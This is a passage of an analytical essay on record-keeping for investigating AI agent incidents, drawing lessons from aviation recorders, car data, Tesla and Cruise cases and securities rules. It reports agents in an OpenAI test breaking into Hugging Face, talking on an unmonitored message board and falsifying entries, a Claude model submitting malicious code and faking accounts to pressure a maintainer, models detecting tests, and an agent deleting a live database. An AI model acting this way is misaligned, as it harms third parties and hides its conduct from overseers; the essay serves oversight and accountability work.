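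OpenAI's actions from 19 July carry more legal risk. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, and by 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's staff wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster. OpenAI reports that it preserved the files in the outside account before removing them, but does not mention copying the machines' disks before wiping them. Security teams have good reason to wipe an infected machine quickly, because the attacker may still be active while they make a full copy.

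### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI found earlier activity as it kept investigating. Willison's timeline, from early August, has an agent first writing a file to the package server on 8 May. OpenAI's report, published three weeks after that timeline, dates the first known file to 20 April.

The report also lists warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

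These may be the most useful facts in either report for a claimant alleging carelessness, and OpenAI is their only source. An agent's transcript cannot show what its developer's employees knew, and METR had no mandate to examine the alerts, chat messages and on-call notes that contain that evidence.

A letter from 15 state attorneys general, dated 3 August, told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal reviews and staff concerns about testing, and warned that failing to do so could lead to spoliation sanctions. After receiving it, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect litigation.

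The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Under one of its sixteen requests, OpenAI must identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) also requires OpenAI to report any loss of relevant documents immediately. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. In an ordinary lawsuit, the opposing party often has to discover such a loss itself.

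The subpoena's standard instructions suit office documents better than agent logs. They call for page images, with no more than 1,000 in a folder, on a CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive. At 500 words a page, 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each would fill about 5.9 million pages. Alabama can agree to another format under the instructions, and doing so would be sensible.

In early September, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Bonta had also opened an investigation. Unlike METR, state attorneys general can demand records about OpenAI's own conduct.

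### A replayed attack in Britain

Investigators of another incident that July could run the model again, which METR could not do. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

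One possible explanation was that the model thought the whole scenario was simulated. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute tested this by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model about this separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The original transcript could not have shown either result, because it recorded only one run under one set of facts.

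The replay does not establish what the model assumed during the original run, because the model may not have believed the added statement that the person was real. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. They may therefore have attacked less because they behave better, or only because they are better at recognising tests.

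Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A month earlier, it had reviewed four other break-ins by Claude models during tests and found recklessness but no attempt at concealment. A developer's harsh verdict on its own model is more credible than a favourable one, because the developer has an interest in looking good. Anthropic still decides which of its records outsiders can use to check either kind of verdict.

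### An ordinary operator

Most operators will not have a team of researchers or $400,000 of computing power, but most of their incidents will be far simpler. In an invented example, a company that handles online bookings for dentists has two engineers and a coding agent. An engineer asks the agent to tidy up a test system, and at 14:07 it deletes the live appointments database.

The cloud host's audit log shows the deletion request and the access key that the agent used. The transcript saved on the engineer's laptop shows that the agent found the key in an old file and mistook the live database for the test copy. The key's settings show that it allowed the agent to delete anything in the account. The engineers could establish all this by the end of the day without using an AI to read the evidence.

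Investigators will probably also ask the agent why it made the deletion, and it may well write a convincing apology. The model produces that answer afterwards from whatever is still in its context, so it is weaker evidence than the reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion. That earlier reasoning may also leave out the real cause.

Records held by other companies are harder to get. The dentists' company might want to know whether the agent's vendor had seen the same mistake with other customers, because a known fault would strengthen a claim against the vendor, but only the vendor can answer that. As in the tubing case, the engineers should also copy the key's settings before changing them.

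The table compares the four inquiries. The last row is the invented case.

| Inquiry | Records available | Missing or doubtful | Who controlled access | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's review of its logs | More than 17,000 events from the attack | The attacker's instructions, reasoning and identity | Hugging Face | Who was responsible, until OpenAI compared records |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; 1.2 million message-board entries | Exact times; just under 10% of activity on the board; use of the main model; some entries that agents falsified | OpenAI | Why many agents stopped at once; what OpenAI's staff knew; whether the agents would have gone further |
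| UK AI Security Institute's replay | Repeated runs with changed facts | Certainty about what the model assumed in the original run | The institute for the test; Anthropic for the model | Whether newer models behave better or recognise tests |
| Deleted bookings database | Audit log, transcript and key settings | The vendor's records of similar mistakes | The operator, the cloud host and the vendor, each for its own records | Whether the vendor knew of the fault |

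## What record-keeping duties achieved in aviation, road vehicles and securities trading

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to share them. After an airline accident in the United States, investigators do not need the airline's agreement, because airliners must carry recorders and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody of them. Carmakers and securities firms have also long had to follow record-keeping rules. Yet companies in all three industries have lost, withheld or never made some of the records that mattered most.

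### A duty that starts with the accident

Airliners must carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude and engine settings. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversations, radio calls and background sounds. Both run automatically, so nobody at the airline chooses what to record.

*Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to preserve the wreckage and all records of the aircraft's operation, maintenance and crew until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. These duties do not depend on whether anybody might sue, so an airline cannot argue, as the freight broker in the salmon case could, that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit until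 day 45.

The rule also lets people move wreckage before investigators take over, but only to free the injured or trapped, or to protect the wreckage or the public. If possible, they must document the wreckage's original position with photographs, sketches and notes. A similar rule for AI agents would have let OpenAI's staff wipe compromised machines in July 2026, but required them to copy the disks first if possible.

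### The voice recording from Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The aircraft landed safely with its power on, so the voice recorder kept running. It could hold only two hours of sound, so it recorded over the oldest part.

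Alaska Airlines' manual told pilots to stop the recorder after an accident, if possible, by pulling its circuit breaker. The crew did not do so. Two days later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the accident "a very chaotic event" and said maintenance staff had gone to get the recorder at about the two-hour mark, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024).

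The times in NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) suggest that the cockpit voice recorder kept running for more than three hours after the plug came off. The plug came off at 17:12, and the surviving audio starts at 18:31, more than an hour after the landing. If the recorder kept exactly the last two hours of sound, it ran until about 20:31. Pulling its circuit breaker by 19:12, more than an hour and a half after the landing, would have saved the sound of the blowout.

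Because the audio was lost, investigators could not tell whether anything besides the noise had kept the captain and a flight attendant from talking over the interphone. They needed to know this to decide whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training.

The flight data survived, as did the data on a third recorder, a type that airlines fit voluntarily for their own safety monitoring. The third recorder's data covered the accident flight and the eight before it, and Boeing's engineers used it to estimate the forces that had gradually worked the plug loose.

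Boeing's workers never created the record that would have helped most, a record of the plug's removal. They had opened the plug in the factory so that others could repair some rivets, and somebody had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection. None of the workers said they knew who had opened the plug. Boeing had known about problems with compliance with that procedure for at least ten years.

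Investigators still proved that the bolts were missing, because the bolt holes showed none of the damage that bolts would have caused. An agent's mistake leaves no such physical evidence, so if the scaffold in the tubing case never logged the contract search, there may be no other evidence to examine.

### How 30 minutes became 25 hours

When the United States introduced cockpit voice recorders in 1966, they held 30 minutes of audio. Regulators later raised the minimum to two hours. That is usually enough for a crash, which cuts the power and stops the recorder, but it is often too short for a near miss, because the recorder keeps running and can record over the incident as the aircraft lands and perhaps takes off again.

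In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio. In October 2018, the NTSB recommended that these recorders keep 25 hours of audio. It has since listed 22 investigations hampered by overwritten recordings, ten of which involved runway incursions.

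The NTSB had already tried a simpler remedy in 2002, when it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, to make operators switch off the recorder after any reportable event. The FAA issued a notice advising operators to add this step to their checklists, but more than twenty years later, crews were still forgetting. After flight 1282, Alaska Airlines also made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible, so the job no longer depends only on pilots who have just been through an emergency. Operators of AI agents have the same weakness if their litigation holds depend on the engineer who is trying to fix the fault.

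A 2015 European regulation required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built from 2021, and an international standard adopted in 2016 set the same date for large commercial aircraft. The FAA did not propose a US rule until December 2023, a month before flight 1282. Congress then required the longer recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and on existing ones by May 2030. The FAA finished its own rule in February 2026, more than seven years after the NTSB's recommendation. In an August notice to operators, FAA (2026) gave February 2027 as the date for another group of new aircraft.

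The delay was expensive because replacing a recorder costs more than installing a longer-running one in a new aircraft. According to FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), building a 25-hour recorder into a new aircraft costs at most $5,209 more than building in a two-hour one. Replacing the recorders in 23,273 existing aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its own rule partly because of this cost. Most AI agents would be cheaper to correct, since keeping logs longer may require only a new setting and more storage.

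Pilots' unions objected to the longer recordings on privacy grounds because they feared leaks and discipline, and thought crews might talk less freely. A 25-hour recording also covers earlier flights that have nothing to do with the accident. The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against pilots' licences, but it does not control what an airline does with a recorder afterwards. AI agents' logs raise a similar problem, because they contain messages from employees and customers who had no part in the incident.

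Flight recorder rules still do not cover some aircraft. In July 2026, the NTSB's *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* repeated earlier calls for crash-resistant recorders on certain aircraft.

### Finding the cause without deciding who pays

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and leaves courts to decide who should pay. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over that accident, though the NTSB's regulations let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. Separating the two tasks makes it easier for companies and crews to speak openly, and lets investigators criticise a procedure without deciding a lawsuit.

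The same statute restricts access to voice and video recordings. A party can obtain one only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to the case, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. These limits do not cover flight data, so a claimant normally has other evidence.

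Legislators could treat a model's chain of thought in the same way, letting investigators see all of it and claimants see only what a fair trial required. The case for this is weaker than in aviation, where the restrictions protect pilots' conversations at work. A model's reasoning may contain customers' personal details or a developer's trade secrets, but courts can already issue protective orders for those. Claimants would also have fewer other sources of evidence than in aviation. If a court withheld the transcript of the tubing order, the manufacturer might have no other evidence of what the agent read.

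METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions of fault, but METR had none of the NTSB's legal powers. Copying only aviation's limits on evidence would protect companies without giving investigators those powers.

### What a car's recorder keeps

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. US regulations do not require one, but they specify what it must store if the manufacturer fits one. The required data include the car's speed and the use of the accelerator and brake in the five seconds before a crash, the change in speed during the impact, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. If an airbag inflates, the recorder must lock the data so that a later event cannot overwrite it.

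Data from a car's event data recorder are easier to access than most agent logs. The manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need that person's consent or a court order to access them. A claimant's expert can therefore often establish, without asking the carmaker, whether a driver braked.

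Five seconds of pre-crash data turned out to be too little for many crashes. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued a rule extending the recording period to 20 seconds and increasing the readings from two a second to ten. The list of required data still omits what a car's cameras detected and what its software planned to do, and the manufacturer controls those records.

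### The snapshot that Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, while driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. McGee dropped a phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

Teslas automatically send crash data to the manufacturer, according to Philip Koopman, an engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt within moments, and the car marked its own copy for deletion.

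Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had never received the full snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that Tesla had searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, and found neither.

The claimants found the snapshot only because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but this could have started a software update and put the data at risk. Instead, a hacker working with the claimants examined a forensic copy and within minutes found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

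The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter a default judgment or treat the car as defective. They cited a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy of the data in its central database. Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, and ordered the company only to reimburse the cost of recovering it.

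At the trial in 2025, both sides relied on the recovered data. A video made from the snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The claimants argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

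In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features and could not brake or steer. A record of what a system detected is therefore not enough to show that it could have acted. The company also stated that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and that the car had issued five warnings in the last 75 seconds. A recorder that kept only five seconds of data would have missed much of this, so Tesla also benefited from the longer records.

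The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data's effect on the verdict is unclear. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the alleged deletion when discussing the punitive award. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", but Tesla called it irrelevant in its motion.

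Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla.

The jury heard about the data only because a second copy had survived outside Tesla's control. Such recoveries may become rarer. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and the same method would not work on a similar accident today. Operators of agents already face this access problem when a developer gives them encrypted reasoning that they can store but not read.

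Another Florida case shows how long a claimant may wait when the manufacturer holds the records. In October 2025, a state judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025, four days before the hearing on sanctions.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a full recording of its worst accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

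Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day but did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, and that internet problems had interrupted some of the showings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

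California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The payments totaled just over $2.1 million, but the suspension hurt Cruise much more because it could not run driverless cars in California without a permit.

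None of the regulators had to prove that the omission had made the pedestrian's injuries worse. But they could compare Cruise's account with the video, and California could stop the company's cars. The short incident reports that state AI laws require would be much harder to check if the developer had deleted the transcript. Regulators also couldn't stop an ordinary business from running a purchasing agent by suspending its permit, because it doesn't need one.

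### Bankers' text messages

Securities firms write and store their own records under detailed rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 17a-3 lists records that a broker must make, such as a note of each customer's order. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the main ledgers for six years, and order records and business communications for three. All of these must be easy to access for the first two years. The SEC's examiners can ask to see them without filing a lawsuit.

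Brokers long had to keep electronic records in write-once storage. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, they can instead use a system with an audit trail from which the original record can be recreated after any change or deletion.

Saved messages have exposed serious misconduct in finance. In November 2014, American, British and Swiss regulators fined six banks more than $4 billion over attempts to manipulate currency rates. They relied heavily on chats in which traders at rival banks had shared information about clients' orders. The chat systems had saved those messages, but other traders did business on personal phones, and their employers kept no record of it.

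In December 2021, the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not saved the messages. Supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages had also broken it. A second regulator fined JPMorgan another $75 million. By late 2024, the SEC had fined more than 100 firms a total of more than $2 billion for similar failures.

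The SEC had to show only that the firm had not kept messages the rule covered. It did not have to prove that any customer had lost money or that a missing message concealed fraud. Rule 37(e), by contrast, applies only in a lawsuit and only when lost records cannot be recovered, and its severe sanctions also require proof of intent. An operator weighing the cost of storage against the risk of a penalty would take the SEC's approach far more seriously.

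The fines also show that the rule had achieved little without enforcement. It had covered business communications for decades, yet senior staff at the largest firms ignored it. Critics, including two SEC commissioners, argued that no firm could capture every stray message. The SEC partly accommodated this objection in September 2024, when it did not fine Qatalyst Partners, which had reported and corrected its own failures.

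Agents can also communicate outside the channels their operators monitor, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A rule covering only designated message channels would have missed those exchanges. A company's logs would also miss such exchanges if an employee gave the same task to an agent on a personal account.

### Many agents and several companies

Aviation's system depends on accidents being rare. The FAA counted about 23,000 existing aircraft with voice recorders, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one test. No agency could take custody of the evidence each time an agent made a mistake, and most mistakes would not justify it. A preservation rule for agents would therefore need a list of reportable events, as aviation has. Deciding which events to list would be difficult, because an agent can cause a $68,000 loss without anything happening that looks like an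 accident.

The aviation rule also requires only the operator to preserve records. That works for recorders on the operator's own aircraft, but not for the factory records, which Boeing held. An agent's records are spread across even more companies. If the manufacturer in the tubing case had the same duty as an airline, it would have to save its instructions, mail and database logs, but the vendor could still edit the system prompt and the developer could still delete its copy of the transcript. A workable rule would have to bind the vendor and developer too, or require the vendor to give the manufacturer a full transcript.

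Vehicle recorders are easier to standardize because all cars have basic features in common, such as speed and braking. A purchasing agent and a hiring agent have much less in common, but both make tool calls, so a common standard could cover the time, request and reply of each call. Those records would not establish whether the purchasing agent should have followed a notice clause or whether the hiring agent should have rejected an applicant.

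The securities rules avoid some of these difficulties because they regulate the firm, whatever technology it uses. A broker that lets an AI agent write to clients presumably has to keep those messages for three years under the existing rule. That would preserve what the agent told the client, but not necessarily the system prompt or the research it read beforehand.

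## Which records to keep, for how long, and at what cost

Securities regulators tell brokers which records to keep and for how many years. Nobody has done this for most AI agents, but researchers and standards bodies have drafted lists of what to record. The lists broadly agree, but they are much vaguer about how long to keep the records. Companies often give storage costs as a reason for deleting logs early, but plain text costs very little to store.

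### From causes to records

The most detailed proposal is the 2025 framework for incident analysis by Ezell and colleagues. Its forerunner was *Visibility into AI Agents*, in which Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to find out what agents are doing: identifiers that show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because they first wanted to understand the effects on privacy and the concentration of power.

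Ezell and colleagues list records that could help confirm or rule out each of the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors that can cause an incident. If the tubing vendor's scaffold should have removed hidden text from emails, the scaffold's log would show whether it did. If the contract search failed because a file server was down, the error message would show that. If the model found the notice clause and misread it, its reasoning would be the best evidence.

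They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The run | A redacted log, or only the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings such as temperature and random seed | Design and training documents, and change logs |
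| The tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and what data it collects about users | Each call and reply, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For the most serious incidents, they would also give investigators secure access to the model itself.

Companies would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needed more investigation. Ezell and colleagues do not set a number of days but recommend practices similar to Anthropic's 30-day default. An extension helps only if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. The manufacturer would notice 40 tonnes of tubing the next morning, but the staffing agency in Lyon took four months to notice that its agent was rejecting older applicants.

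They suggest setting longer retention periods from the start where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. These longer periods would apply to the tubing agent.

### Memory, identity and chance

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to extend the list for attacks on agents. It adds everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, the messages between agents, and the identity behind each tool call, which shows whether an agent acted with a particular employee's permissions or its own. It also includes how much freedom the agent had in practice as well as on paper, since an employee who approves every request without reading it provides little supervision.

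An agent's memory makes it harder to choose a retention period for logs. Suppose a fraudulent invoice in January leads a payments agent to save a false bank account in its memory, and in August the agent pays a real supplier's bill into that account. If the operator deletes logs after six months, it will already have deleted the record of where the account number came from. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum may be too short for this kind of slow attack. The operator could solve much of the problem cheaply by keeping a record of each memory entry's origin for as long as the agent can use that entry.

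The log should also include the random choices made during the run, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026). Mahale constructs a simple agent in which a search result and a later action each determine half of the outcome. The action follows the search result nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Suppose an engineer replays a run in which the action did the opposite, changing the search result but keeping the same random choices. The action also flips, so the two changes cancel out and the outcome stays the same. The engineer might conclude that the search result had no influence, although it directly determined half of the outcome. If the log included the random choices, the engineer could see why the outcome didn't change.

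Mahale proved this only for constructed examples and does not know how often such cancellation occurs in real agents. Still, where the software uses a random seed, saving it takes a few bytes.

### Logging standards

Two draft standards could make such lists ordinary engineering practice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November draft of the international logging standard 24970, describes log entries that contain a time, source, event type, data and severity level. A company following it would choose which events to log based on risk. It would have to justify that choice in its technical documentation, along with any storage limits, its privacy constraints and what the system does when the log is full.

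This flexibility makes sense for a standard that must cover both medical scanners and purchasing agents, but it also lets a vendor argue that contract searches carry little risk and need no log entry. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, goes further on retention. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is sensible because it ties the retention period to how long the damage takes to surface. But damage to property counts as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so a $68,000 overpayment for copper would not extend the period. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which could cover a missing approval.

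CEN's drafters had little guidance on what a log must contain. Mahale found that the European Commission's request for the standard covers logging in 32 words, which only refer back to the vague Article 12 of the AI Act.

In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard is meant to supply the technical foundation and the European one to connect it to the Act. Both standards may still change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, but they have not yet agreed on how many months to keep the logs.

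### What storage costs

Suppose an operator's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, each with a million tokens of inputs and outputs. A token of English text averages about four characters, or four bytes, so one run takes up 4 megabytes and a day's runs take up 40 gigabytes. After six months, the operator holds about 7.3 terabytes.

Amazon's list price for standard storage in its main US region has long been 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. At that price, storing six months of logs would cost $168 a month, or about $5.50 a day. Running the agents would cost $1,000 a day even if the model cost only 10 cents per million tokens.

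| What the operator keeps | Amount held | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Text of every run for 30 days | 1.2 TB | $28 |
| Text of every run for six months | 7.3 TB | $168 |
| Text of every run for two years | 29 TB | $672 |
| Text of every run for ten years | 146 TB | $3,358 |
| Every request in full for six months | 369 TB | About $8,500 |
| Activations of every run for six months | 2.4 million TB | About $55 million |

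These figures leave out backups, search indexes and the staff who maintain them. A second copy would double the storage bill. Screenshots could raise it much more, since 200 half-megabyte images take up 25 times as much space as the text of a run.

The fifth row shows that saving every request in full is an expensive mistake. A scaffold usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so a run of 100 steps that each add 10,000 tokens sends 50.5 million tokens, of which only one million are new. The scaffold should therefore save each piece of text once and note which pieces went into each request. It also has to record any passage it shortened or dropped, so that an investigator can tell what the model received.

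A model's internal activations take up far more space than its text. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token. That comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a run of a million tokens. Keeping the activations for six months would cost about $180 per run, compared with a twentieth of a cent for the text.

Storing activations is seldom worth the cost, because the developer can recompute them later from the weights and the exact text. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills 2 terabytes and costs $46 a month to store, however many runs it has performed. It is therefore best value to keep the complete inputs and outputs of each run, the settings, and one copy of each model version. The developer also has to keep software and hardware that can run the old version, which will probably cost more than the storage. The archived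 copy needs strong protection, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model.

Under the EU AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. Mahale points out that the description of a system must therefore be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. Privacy is a much better reason to delete logs early than the price of storage, since storing ten years of text would cost this operator only about $40,000 a year.

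### The argument over zero data retention

Ezell and colleagues would restrict which customers can use zero data retention. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible for those customers, but think strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026 went further. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule is meant to catch misuse such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

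Many businesses had promised their own customers that no outside company would store their data. Axios reported in August that Anthropic expected its data retention requirement to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and said it could hurt the business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI kept zero retention. Two weeks after OpenAI previewed its own monitoring system, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after customers complained.

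Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November, still sets a minimum retention period of 30 days by default. It allows zero retention only as a temporary exception for eligible customers' internal applications. A vendor that rents purchasing agents to other companies would need separate terms with Anthropic to offer those companies zero retention.

The episode suggests that one developer will struggle to impose an unpopular retention rule while its rivals offer more privacy. A law covering all developers would remove that competitive pressure. But the new designs also weaken the case for requiring developers to keep readable copies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both think they can detect misuse while the customer controls the data.

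For accidents, whether anyone keeps a transcript matters more than whether the developer does. It would be sensible to allow zero retention only if the operator or its vendor keeps a complete log for a set period. The Justice Department's memorandum already steers prosecutors toward this approach. Without this condition, a customer might keep the data only as long as misuse monitoring requires.

The raw chain of thought needs a separate arrangement, because customers can save it only in an encrypted form that they cannot read. The customer could keep the encrypted text, and the developer would have to promise to keep the key for the same period, which would take almost no storage space. Neither could read the reasoning alone, but an investigator with authority over both could obtain the text and the key and decrypt it.

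### Personal data and the right to deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what their purpose requires and to keep it no longer than necessary, even when storage is cheap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies both principles to AI logs, so a provider needs a deletion policy as well as a retention policy. An operator can justify keeping logs by naming a purpose, such as investigating harm, and setting a date on which ordinary logs expire. The possibility that customers' messages might be useful one day would be a weak justification for keeping them for ten years.

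Redaction protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If the staffing agency in Lyon removed applicants' ages and graduation dates from its logs, it would also remove the evidence of age discrimination. Replacing names with codes preserves more, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data coded this way. It is usually better to keep the original under tight access controls and redact only the copies that leave the company, though heavy redaction can make those copies useless too, as happened with OpenAI's 19 billion redactions.

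People can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR makes exceptions where another law requires the company to keep the data or where someone needs it for a legal claim. An operator can therefore refuse to delete the transcript of a disputed run, but can't use one dispute to justify keeping every other customer's transcripts. A person who needs their data for a legal claim can also ask the company to keep it when the company no longer needs it, and to stop using it for other purposes. An applicant in Lyon could use this right to save the log if they asked before it expired.

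A company can encrypt its log so that it can erase personal data by destroying keys, without breaking the hash chain. In the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, software derives a separate key for each log entry from a master key that covers a certain period. Anyone with the master key can derive a deleted entry key again, so the company has to destroy or replace the master key material to erase an entry. If one master key covered a week of bookings, destroying it to erase one customer's data would make everyone else's entries from that week unreadable, including any that were in dispute. A separate master key for each run or customer would avoid that. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining metadata may still identify someone.

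### Secrets and who can read them

A complete agent log is an attractive target for attackers because it may contain contracts, medical details, and passwords and other credentials that the agent came across, such as the access key that the dentists' coding agent found in an old file. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to track the credentials used for each tool call, but the scaffold can record a credential's identifier or hash instead of the secret.

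Access controls can limit the remaining risk. Anthropic says only a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations retained under its 30-day rule, and that a log they cannot alter records each access. Letting customers hold the encryption keys protects them if data is stolen from Anthropic, but a customer who later becomes a defendant could destroy the key and make the log unreadable. A court would probably treat that as destroying the log. The operator could guard against this loss by depositing a spare key with an outside firm that releases it only to a court or an agreed investigator.

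Vendors and developers also have secrets, such as system prompts, scaffold code and weights. They have good reason to object to publishing these records but little reason to object to keeping them, since access can be restricted. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, and US courts already use protective orders for trade secrets.

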